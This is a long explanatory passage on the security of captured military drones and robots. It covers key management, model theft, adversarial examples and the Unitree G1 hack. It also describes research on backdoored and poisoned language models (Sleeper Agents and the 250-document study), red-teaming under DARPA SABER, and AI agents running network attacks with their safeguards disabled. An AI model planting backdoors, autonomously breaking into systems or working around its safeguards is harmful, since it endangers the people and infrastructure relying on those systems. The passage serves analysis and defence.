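HUR has done this with many captured machines. Khomenko's *Sanctions Bypassed* reports that in April 2026 it listed parts from the United States, Switzerland, China, Taiwan and the Netherlands in a Russian reconnaissance drone its specialists had taken apart. In November it counted 93 foreign electronic components in a Geran-5, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile*. Comparing several drones can reveal more than examining one. UNITED24 Media's *Western-Made Parts in Russian Drones* describes two drones, from strikes in 2025 and 2026, with components that were not readily available on the open market, which suggests a deliberate and organised effort to buy them.

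UNITED24 Media is a Ukrainian government project, and Ukraine wants to put pressure on the companies and countries involved. But these claims are easier to test than most claims about drones, because a manufacturer can check a serial number against its own records. Acting on them is harder, because a serial number may lead to the first buyer, but the part could then have passed through several resellers. Ukrainian authorities say that about 60 percent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China.

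### Flying captured drones again

On 5 June 2026 the Russian defence ministry said that one of its soldiers had captured a Vampire, a six-rotor Ukrainian drone that weighs about 50 kilograms and can carry up to 15 kilograms of bombs or supplies. The ministry said the drone had dropped its load and was flying back when its battery ran flat, forcing it to land between the two armies. It said the soldier, call sign Tikhiy, reached the drone despite mines and brought it back almost undamaged. *Боец бригады «Волки» захватил гексакоптер Vampire ВСУ*, a report by the Russian armed forces' television channel Zvezda (Звезда), includes ministry-supplied footage from a Russian reconnaissance drone. The explanation is believable because the troops could have checked the battery once they had the drone, but the ministry did not say what they learned from the drone.

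The larger claim is that Russia repairs such drones and uses them against Ukrainian troops. A Russian technician with the call sign Voron told the state news agency RIA Novosti in August 2026 that soldiers had restored more than 170 captured Vampires since January 2025. He said the drones were dropping anti-tank mines on Ukrainian troops, and that intercepted radio conversations showed the Ukrainians could not understand why their own drone was bombing them. Вести.ru's *Бойцы ВС РФ успешно атакуют ВСУ восстановленными трофейными "Вампирами"* presents this as a success. The total is about nine drones a month, which does not seem excessive for a long front where crews fly heavy drones every night. But it comes from one anonymous man speaking to his own side's media, and the detail about the confused Ukrainians would be useful as propaganda.

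If Voron is right, Russia has attacked Ukraine's army with captured Ukrainian drones, which it recovered from the ground rather than seized in flight. It would not have needed Ukrainian encryption keys, because technicians can keep the frame, motors and camera and fit their own radio and flight computer. Encryption therefore does little to prevent the hardware from being reused. A repaired Vampire also looks and sounds like a friendly one, so Ukrainians below it may react too late.

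Collecting the drones is dangerous, as Tikhiy's walk past the mines suggests. Another Russian brigade hangs a sling from a drone to hook enemy quadcopters lying on the ground. Теляшев (2026), in *Дроноводы 8-й бригады "воруют" БПЛА противника, цепляя их с помощью "хваталки"*, quotes an officer who admits that the wind swings the sling about but says his men have already retrieved more than one drone.

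### The Shahed that went to America

The best-documented case of copying is the American LUCAS attack drone. SpektreWorks, an Arizona company, designed it by reverse-engineering Iran's Shahed-136, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Deploys Cheap Attack Drone Copied From Iranian Technology* (2025). The United States announced its first use in combat on 28 February 2026, against Iran. Sandboxx's *US embraces shanzhai with copycat Iranian drone* quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East: "We took them back to America, made them better, and fired them right back." His command had already said that it modelled the drones on Shaheds, as Air Data News' *US confirms use of kamikaze drones in Iran* reports. These statements are strong evidence of copying, because an army seldom volunteers that its weapon is a copy.

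It is less clear how closely LUCAS copies the Shahed. FlightGlobal says the engineers reportedly worked from a Shahed-136 that Ukrainian forces had recovered. It gives LUCAS a range of 434 nautical miles, or about 800 kilometres. NV's *U.S. deploys its own Shahed drone derivative* says they started with an intact Shahed-131, a smaller model, and cites analysts who think LUCAS borrows only some of its parts. Either way, the Americans gained a cheap design already proven in war, while Iran had gained much less that it could use from the RQ-170.

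If the drone did come from Ukraine, Iran suffered because Russia lost it. A country that sells robots or shares their design therefore depends on how carefully its customers use them. A copy can fall into enemy hands too. Militarnyi's *LUCAS* reports that by 2 March, two days after the drone's first use in combat was announced, someone had posted a video of a LUCAS lying in the Iraqi desert.

### Drones that harm whoever opens them

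An owner can also try to make a captured drone dangerous to examine. In April 2025, Forbes reported that Ukraine was putting malware in its drones, according to Euromaidan Press. The malware could supposedly burn out the USB port of a computer connected to the drone, stop anyone from installing new software, or take control of a reused drone and reveal its new operator's location.

The evidence for these details is thin. UAS Vision's *Ukraine’s Trojan Horse Drones Expose Russian Operators After Capture* traces them to a social media video and a Reddit post that featured it. dev.ua's *Russians complained that captured Ukrainian FPV drones contain computer viruses* attributes the complaints to Russians who reprogram Ukrainian drones brought down by jamming. People who reuse captured drones have an honest reason to warn one another, which makes the story somewhat more credible. Blocking new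 software is fairly easy. Burning out a port is harder because software alone can rarely do it, so the drone would probably need an extra circuit. To give away an operator's position, the drone would need to keep a working transmitter that its new owner had not noticed or removed.

Even a few real infections could slow the enemy down, since technicians would have to treat every captured drone as infected. The usual precaution is to connect it only to a spare computer with no network connection and no important files, preferably far from the front. This is easy in a laboratory but inconvenient in a cellar where soldiers are trying to get a drone flying again by evening.

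A captured drone can also explode. In *Russian soldiers captured a Ukrainian exploding drone*, Ankel relays a Kyiv Post report that Russian soldiers hacked a Ukrainian drone's controls and landed it, but it blew up while they were photographing it, killing several of them. The report relies on one source in Ukrainian military intelligence. Even if the explosion happened, it may not have been a trap, because a warhead that fails to detonate on landing can go off later when someone moves it.

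### Why encryption is not enough

A stolen phone can stay locked because the thief does not know the passcode. A robot working alone has nobody to enter one, so it must carry everything needed to unlock the data it uses to read its map, recognise targets and check its orders. If an enemy captures the robot while it is running, that data may already be unlocked, and encryption then protects very little.

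In May 2026 Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics* reported that Russia had taken apart a Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine uses against Russian supply roads, but had not obtained the software that makes it effective. In October Dmitry Kuzyakin, the chief designer at a Russian drone centre, said that the Hornet has no "smart" AI, only preset algorithms for navigation and for recognising objects, according to Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026). In December he said that his engineers had broken into its computer and kept it in a "cybernetic sleep", in which it flew simulated missions and destroyed simulated targets until they understood how it worked. *Российские инженеры взломали мозг украинского дрона "Хорнет"* (Миронов, 2026) also reports his claim that they gained access to its protocols and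 data libraries.

Kuzyakin's side benefits if people believe him, and he gave no details that an outsider could check. But the method makes sense. Engineers routinely test flight computers with simulated sensor readings, and a captured computer that receives convincing readings will unlock its data as it would on a real mission. By Kerckhoffs's principle, knowing the protocols should not be enough to read or fake Ukrainian messages if the keys are different or have changed.

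Data that the robot records but never needs to read is much easier to protect. In public-key encryption, one key encrypts a message and a different key decrypts it. A robot can carry only the encryption key and use it to encrypt its flight log and video as it records them, while the decryption key stays at headquarters. An enemy who opens the robot then gets at most the last moments of the recording, which are still in its working memory. But the crew can't view the recording on the spot either.

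For everything else, the simplest protection is to store less data. A drone does not have to store its launch site if it can return to a different landing place, and it can erase each stretch of its route after flying it. But without a log, engineers struggle to find out why drones crash, and a drone that has erased its route cannot retrace it when the link fails.

The designers can also keep keys only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. The crew loads the keys before launch, and they are erased if the drone breaks up or its battery dies. A Vampire that really had landed with a flat battery would have lost any keys stored this way. But a brief loss of power in the air would also erase them, and the drone could then no longer receive its operator's commands. The erasure also isn't instant. In 2008, researchers at Princeton University showed that ordinary memory chips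 keep their contents for seconds after losing power, and for much longer when cold. If the drone lands with its power still on, the keys remain in memory.

A tamper-resistant chip stores the key and does the decryption itself, so the key never passes through the main computer. Some chips also erase the key when a sensor detects someone cutting into the casing. These protections make copying the key slow and expensive, though a well-equipped laboratory may eventually succeed. An enemy can still run the whole captured robot in a simulator and have the chip decrypt the data. A secure chip adds almost nothing to the cost of a $23 million Reaper, but a crew that builds small drones from shop parts may have neither the chip nor anyone who can set it up properly.

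### One key or many

An enemy will eventually extract some keys, so the army also has to limit what the enemy can do with each one. Suppose all the robots in a fleet share one key, the army loses five robots a day at random times, and each loss gives the enemy the key at once. The army needs six hours to change the key. If it loses another robot during the change, it has to start again, because that robot may already hold the new key.

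The key is then safe only when the army has lost no robots in the past six hours. On average it loses 5 × 6/24 = 1.25 robots in that time. For random losses, the chance of losing none is e^(−1.25), or about 29 percent. The enemy therefore has a working key about 71 percent of the time:

1 − e^(−1.25) ≈ 0.71

The result depends heavily on how fast the army can change the key and how many robots it loses.

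| Time needed to change the key | Key exposed, with 5 losses a day | Key exposed, with 50 losses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 99% | Practically always |
| 6 hours | 71% | Practically always |
| 1 hour | 19% | 88% |
| 10 minutes | 3% | 29% |

The example overstates the danger in one respect, because many robots burn or explode and extracting a key takes time. If extraction always took longer than six hours, the enemy would never hold the current key, but it could still read any old messages it had recorded. The example also assumes that the army notices every loss immediately, which understates the danger. Changing keys quickly requires radio contact with the whole fleet, and a robot that misses the change because of jamming can no longer communicate with the others.

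If each robot has its own key, losing one exposes only that robot. The army still has to cancel the lost robot's key so that nobody can use it to send false reports. If cancelling a key takes six hours, an average of 1.25 lost robots will have working keys at any time, but none of those keys will let the enemy command the rest of the fleet.

Separate keys add work before every mission and are awkward when robots need to communicate with one another. A fleet of 1,000 robots has 499,500 possible pairs, so giving each pair its own secret key is hardly practical. Public-key methods let robots check one another's identities without sharing a secret, but each robot then needs an up-to-date list of cancelled keys. A robot cut off by jamming won't receive updates to that list, so it will keep accepting messages from a captured robot. The army can instead issue keys that expire at the end of each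 mission, but this risks stranding a robot whose mission runs late.

### Destroying what is left

None of these measures keeps the machine or its design out of enemy hands. Only destroying the machine does that, and attempts often fail. A drone that is meant to explode on its target in effect carries a self-destruct charge, yet some of the AI-equipped drones that Russia sent to Zaporizhzhia did not detonate and remained largely intact. In a reusable drone such as the Vampire, a charge would take up some of the payload, and the crew would have to handle the charge before and after every flight.

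The alternative is to destroy the robot after it comes down, as the United States did with a Reaper in August 2025. A damaged wire shut off the drone's fuel during a 19-hour mission in the Middle East. Its crew, at a base in South Dakota, glided it for nearly ten minutes to a forced landing that buckled its landing gear. According to the Air Force's accident report, quoted by White (2026) in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East*, "sensitive equipment was recovered" and the remaining wreckage was "demolished on site". The report omits who did this, how, and in which country. White notes that American forces commonly bomb disabled aircraft to keep them from an enemy.

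Removing the sensitive parts first was safer than relying on an explosion to destroy them, but someone had to reach the wreck, which would have been far harder with the RQ-170 in Iran. For small drones, the obstacle is mostly cost. Near the front, another cheap drone can sometimes destroy a wreck before the enemy reaches it, but that uses up a drone and a crew's time on a machine worth perhaps a few hundred dollars, so an army that loses dozens a day will leave most of them where they fall.

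## Learned models and AI attackers, 2024 to 2026

Many of the wrecked robots armies leave on the ground now contain a learned model, which takes much longer to replace than a cryptographic key. Since 2024, enemies have also gained AI systems that can find unknown software flaws and break into computer networks without human help.

### What a copied model gives away

A model that recognises targets is a file of numbers, often millions, that training has adjusted until the model labels most pictures correctly. Anyone with the file and the program that runs it can use the model as often as they like without the owner knowing.

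The labels alone can reveal a drone's targets. Ukrainian officials said they could read the target list in the Molniya drones from Zaporizhzhia. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), which draws on The New York Times, reports that, according to local air defence officials, the tests of self-targeting drones concentrated on petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment offices. It isn't clear whether Ukraine also recovered the model's trained weights. Without them, it could not run the model to look for mistakes.

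Investigators have found the same type of Nvidia computer in four families of Russian weapons. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, wrote in July that Russia was using one of them, the V2U drone, to train its neural network. If the Molniya, which has the same computer, runs software developed on the V2U, anyone who studies a wreck of either could find errors in both. The shared computer doesn't prove that they share software, since it can run any model.

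A copy can also reveal something about the training data. Models tend to be more confident about examples from their training than about similar new ones, so an enemy with a photograph of its own hidden depot could estimate whether the other side had the same photograph. A recognition model reveals little more than this because it returns only labels, but a model that writes text can repeat whole passages of its training data. In 2023 researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and obtained more than 10,000 pieces of its training data word for word. An army that trains a robot's planning software on real mission reports should expect an enemy who captures the robot to recover some of them.

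The model's mistakes are probably more useful to an enemy than its training data. If one camouflage pattern in 100,000 made the model miss a lorry, an enemy who tested patterns against live drones would lose a lot of lorries before finding it. With a copy of the model, a computer testing 100 patterns a second would find one in about 17 minutes on average. The owner can run the same search first and retrain the model on the results, which makes mistakes harder to find but doesn't remove them all.

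Every robot with the same model file gives the same answer to the same picture, so a mistake found on one robot can be exploited on all of them. A picture altered to fool one model often fools other models too. In an experiment published in 2017, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues attacked an image classifier run by the company MetaMind without seeing inside it. They sent it 6,400 queries, trained a substitute model on the answers, and altered pictures of handwritten digits until the substitute misread them. MetaMind's model also misread 84 percent of the altered pictures.

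An enemy may therefore not need the file. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered one complete layer of each of two OpenAI language models for less than $20, using only the models' answers. A secure chip can keep an enemy from reading a captured robot's keys, but the enemy can still run the robot in a simulator, collect its answers and train a substitute on them.

Attacks that work on digital pictures often fail on real objects, which move, change size and get muddy. In 2025, Ningfei Wang of the University of California, Irvine, and colleagues took attacks that had worked on academic models and tested them on the traffic-sign recognition in commercial cars. Some succeeded every time against particular functions of certain systems, but the overall success rate was much lower than earlier studies had suggested. One likely reason is that these systems commonly keep a sign in memory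 for a while after recognising it, so hiding it for a moment has no effect.

The same design in a drone would help against some tricks and hurt against others. Suppose a disguise hides a tank in 95 percent of video frames and the drone remembers anything it has recognised once. If the frames are independent, the chance that the tank stays hidden for 30 frames, about a second of video, is

0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21

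or 21 percent. But if a decoy passes for a tank in only 5 percent of frames, the chance that it does so at least once in 30 frames is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 percent. Requiring several recognitions in a row would defeat more decoys and make real tanks easier to hide. In reality neighbouring frames look alike, so a good disguise would last longer than this and a poor decoy would succeed less often.

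### Backdoors

An enemy with access to the training data can create a flaw in the model instead of looking for existing mistakes. The enemy can add examples that teach the model to behave normally until a chosen cue appears, such as an unusual marking on a vehicle. This hidden response is called a backdoor, and the added examples are called poisoned data.

In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment on how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in a language model. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a made-up cue to nonsense text. The backdoor did not form reliably with 100 documents, but with 250 it formed at every size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Those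 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. The result contradicts many researchers' assumption that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the data, so that a very large training set would dilute the poison.

The figure of 250 doesn't carry over to a drone's camera software, because these models handled text and printing nonsense is a much simpler fault than overlooking one army's tanks, but the lack of dilution might. An army can guard its own pictures better than anyone can guard the public web, but developers often start from a model that somebody else trained on public pictures. In another study, Carlini and colleagues calculated that in 2022 an attacker could have replaced 0.01 percent of either of two popular image collections for $60 by buying lapsed web addresses that the collections still listed. Storing a digital fingerprint of each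 picture in the collection prevents this, because a replaced picture no longer matches its fingerprint.

Ordinary testing is bad at finding backdoors because the tester doesn't know what cue triggers them. If one picture in ten million contains the cue, a test on 100,000 pictures has about a 1 percent chance of including it. More training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. This behaviour persisted through standard safety training, especially in the largest models. When the researchers trained the models on prompts that provoked the bad behaviour, some models learned to recognise the real cue more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

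Looking inside the model has worked better. Later in 2024 Anthropic found that a simple detector using those models' internal activity could separate the sabotaged answers from the normal ones almost perfectly. But the researchers had planted these backdoors themselves, and a skilled enemy's might be harder to detect. In February 2026 Microsoft published a scanner that looks for backdoors in language models without knowing the cue. It works best when the cue always produces the same output, and Microsoft warned that it would not catch every kind of backdoor. Both methods need access to the model's files, which an army may not have if it buys a sealed product from a contractor.

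An attacker can also poison a model before it is sent out as an update. A digital signature shows that the update came from the right office and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the model was clean when the office signed it. Proving the software correct doesn't help here, because a correct program can still run a poisoned model.

Robots that take orders in ordinary language have a further weakness, because they can mistake words placed in front of their cameras for instructions.

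### SABER

Nearly all of these results come from laboratories. In March 2025 DARPA announced Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a programme to find out which attacks work on military machines in the field. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that in most earlier demonstrations the researchers had complete control over the data. According to DARPA's *SABER*, nobody had demonstrated poisoning, deceptive patches or model theft in operational settings, so the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

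DARPA's SABER programme is assembling a red team, a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf, to test ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) names a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance by laser, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. When a prospective bidder asked whether fooling a single sensor would be enough, DARPA answered that the red team would have to consider several. This is a harder test than most laboratory studies set, because paint that confuses a colour camera, for instance, may not hide a tank's heat from a thermal camera.

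The red team will also get different amounts of information about the machines, so that DARPA can measure how much access matters. Protecting the model file from capture is worth a lot of money and effort if attacks succeed mainly with a copy of the model, but less if they succeed about as often without one. DARPA's public descriptions of SABER include this plan but not its results.

### The Unitree G1

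The most detailed public study of a hackable modern robot concerns a civilian humanoid, the G1, made by the Chinese company Unitree. For *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre took one apart, examined its software and recorded what it transmitted. They told Unitree about their findings before publishing. Mayoral-Vilches, the lead author, works for Alias Robotics, a robot-security company that develops the AI tool the paper recommends for defending such robots.

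Within five seconds of starting up, the G1 connected to two servers on what the researchers call Chinese infrastructure. During a ten-minute recording on 9 September 2025, it sent a status message of about 4.5 kilobytes every 300 seconds without telling its user. The messages contained battery readings, the robot's orientation, the force and temperature at every joint, and a list of the software that was running. If the connection dropped, the robot restored it within seconds.

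The paper's summary implies that the robot also sent sound and pictures, but the main text says the researchers could not confirm this. They found that the robot's microphones, cameras and laser scanner fed internal channels, which anyone on the same local network could intercept because they were unencrypted. The traffic figures don't settle whether the robot sent this data out. A 4.5-kilobyte status message every 300 seconds averages about 120 bits a second, but the paper gives a rate of about 1.03 million bits a second to one of the servers and doesn't explain the difference. The higher figure may describe short bursts, or the robot may have been sending much more than status messages.

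The G1's protections failed mainly because Unitree reused its keys. Two layers of encryption covered the robot's settings files. The outer layer used the same key on every unit, so the researchers could extract it once and open that layer on all of them. They only partly worked out the inner layer. Several Unitree models also shared one key for the Bluetooth link used in setup, and the software behind that link did not check its input properly, so anyone within Bluetooth range who knew the key could take full control. This breaks Kerckhoffs's principle, which requires the key to stay secret, because Unitree supplied the key with every robot it sold.

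Oddly, the paper also calls this the most mature security its authors had seen in a commercial robot. A comparison table lists the G1 as having no secrets built into its software, but the paper's own findings contradict this. The finding about shared keys matters more than these overall judgments and is easier to check.

Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who found the Bluetooth flaw, said that an infected robot could find and infect other Unitree robots nearby without human help. This is plausible, because each robot has the radio and the key it would need. But their paper with Mayoral-Vilches includes no experiment in which one robot infected another. Unitree said at the end of September 2025 that it had fixed most of the problems and would release updates.

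An army's robots should not share keys with other robots or report to a foreign manufacturer, but a military robot built from commercial parts may do both. The small drones in Ukraine show how readily armies buy such parts. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) also lists reconnaissance and bomb disposal among the uses for which humanoids are entering limited trials. An enemy reading even harmless-looking status messages would learn that a robot was switched on, how much battery it had left and perhaps, from the strain on its joints, whether it was carrying something heavy.

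An infection could also spread from drone to drone. *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station* (Laskov, 2026) summarises a talk by the security researcher Nick Aleks on MAVLink, a message format that many civilian and some military drones use. Aleks's idea is to infect one drone and use it to reach the others or the control station, which already trust its messages. If each drone has its own key, the owner can cut off the infected one, but only after somebody notices the infection.

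### AI as the attacker

Mayoral-Vilches and his colleagues also installed an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal, on the G1 itself. The agent mapped the robot's connections and prepared attacks on the manufacturer's servers. The servers rejected its anonymous logins, and for ethical reasons the researchers did not attempt the logins that might have worked. The experiment therefore showed that an agent could plan an attack from inside a robot, but not whether the attack would succeed.

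Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argued that AI was close to running a whole cyberattack and that AI tools could already handle nearly every stage separately. AI was weakest at the last stage, in which an agent has to decide for itself what to do inside the target. They found no public evidence that any state had deployed a fully autonomous agent. They also thought such an agent would be more dangerous than an out-of-control robot, because software can copy itself, while a robot runs out of fuel and ammunition. An agent that took over robots would combine both dangers, although each robot would still run out of ammunition.

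By late 2026 AI systems could run a whole attack on a well-protected network, at least in a test. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested two OpenAI models on the hardest simulated company network it had built, and reports the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, writes that the network took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, it had no deliberately planted way in.

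| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 78 percent, it would succeed in all twelve attempts only about one time in twenty, so luck probably explains little of the result. Constantin adds that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen on its test networks before. In April, a different company's model had only just become the first to complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

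The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public versions from helping with cyberattacks. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly cautions that the result doesn't show that anyone with the public version could break into a real company. A government with its own model, or with a stolen copy of someone else's, would not face the safeguards.

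A company network also differs from a weapon. It has many computers running ordinary commercial software, and a model can spend hours trying one route after another. A drone in flight may accept only a few kinds of message and be gone in twenty minutes. The maintenance computers, update servers and contractors' offices that support it are more like the test network, and they all hold software or keys that end up in robots. An enemy who captures a drone can also have an AI system search a copy of its software for flaws for as long as necessary, with no defender to notice.

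Results on real products are less one-sided. The AI security company Irregular tests models on real software and hardware, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success on 63 percent of easy challenges, 30 percent of medium ones and 39 percent of hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed between 14 and 17 percent at each level. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. (The higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that the difficulty ratings don't match what is difficult for an AI.)

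The most relevant evidence for drones comes from internet-connected devices, which also run software on small built-in computers. AI found widespread flaws in these devices faster and more cheaply than people could (Geller 2026, *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could*). There is no well-documented public case from 2026 of an AI system finding a flaw in a weapon that an army was using. But armies and their enemies would both have reasons to keep such a discovery secret, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

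### Finding the flaws first

Defenders can use the same systems, and they have the advantage of holding the source code. In August 2025, DARPA ended a two-year competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. In the final, the entrants found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws. The average cost was about $152 a task. Chapman (2026) reports in *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* that AI testing has exposed more than 1,300 weaknesses in 18 British government departments.

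Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, an open-source project that underlies most server firmware, the software that starts the computer. An internal Anthropic model helped find and repair the flaw, but the company expects that the repair could take months to reach machines in use, and they stay vulnerable until it does. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that Google's AI found the same flaw independently. Because people had missed it for 18 years, the two separate discoveries suggest that any government with a comparable model could have found it too.

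Suppose an army finds a flaw in its robots and starts updating them, while an enemy is looking for the same flaw with an equal chance of finding it each day. If the update takes *D* days to reach the whole fleet and the enemy needs *M* days on average, the chance that the enemy finds the flaw before the update is complete is

1 − e^(−*D*/*M*)

| Time to update every robot | Enemy needs a year on average | Enemy needs a month on average |
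|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 22% | 95% |
| 21 days | 6% | 50% |
| 7 days | 2% | 21% |

The search times are invented, but 21 days is the real Pentagon deadline from GAO's 2018 audit. If AI makes the enemy's search twelve times faster, an army that takes 90 days to update its robots goes from fairly safe to almost certainly too late. It would have to update them about twelve times faster to be as safe as before. The example overstates the danger by leaving out robots that receive the update early, but it also understates it by leaving out enemies who obtain the update and use it to work out the flaw.

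AI could help test updates faster, as well as find flaws faster. But someone still has to confirm that the robot flies properly with the update, and a robot cut off by jamming cannot download it.

Armies also want AI to respond to attacks under way. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) describes the US Army's Project Griffin, in which agents would read network sensor data and take defensive action automatically. An Army official worried that enemies might attack the agents themselves, and said having vulnerable agents roaming the network would have "just made it worse". A defensive agent needs permission to shut things down, so an enemy who misled it could use it to disable the army's own equipment.

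A less ambitious method, which needs no AI, is to restart software regularly from a version known to be secure, whether or not anyone has noticed an attack. *Self-Healing by design* (Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen, 2026) proposes this for military systems. It would remove malware that exists only in a robot's working memory. Finner and her colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, have shown the method working for software in cloud-style systems, but they describe most knowledge in the field as still "conceptual and abstract". A drone in flight may not have time to restart. Restarting would also restore any undiscovered flaw in the approved version and any backdoor in the model.
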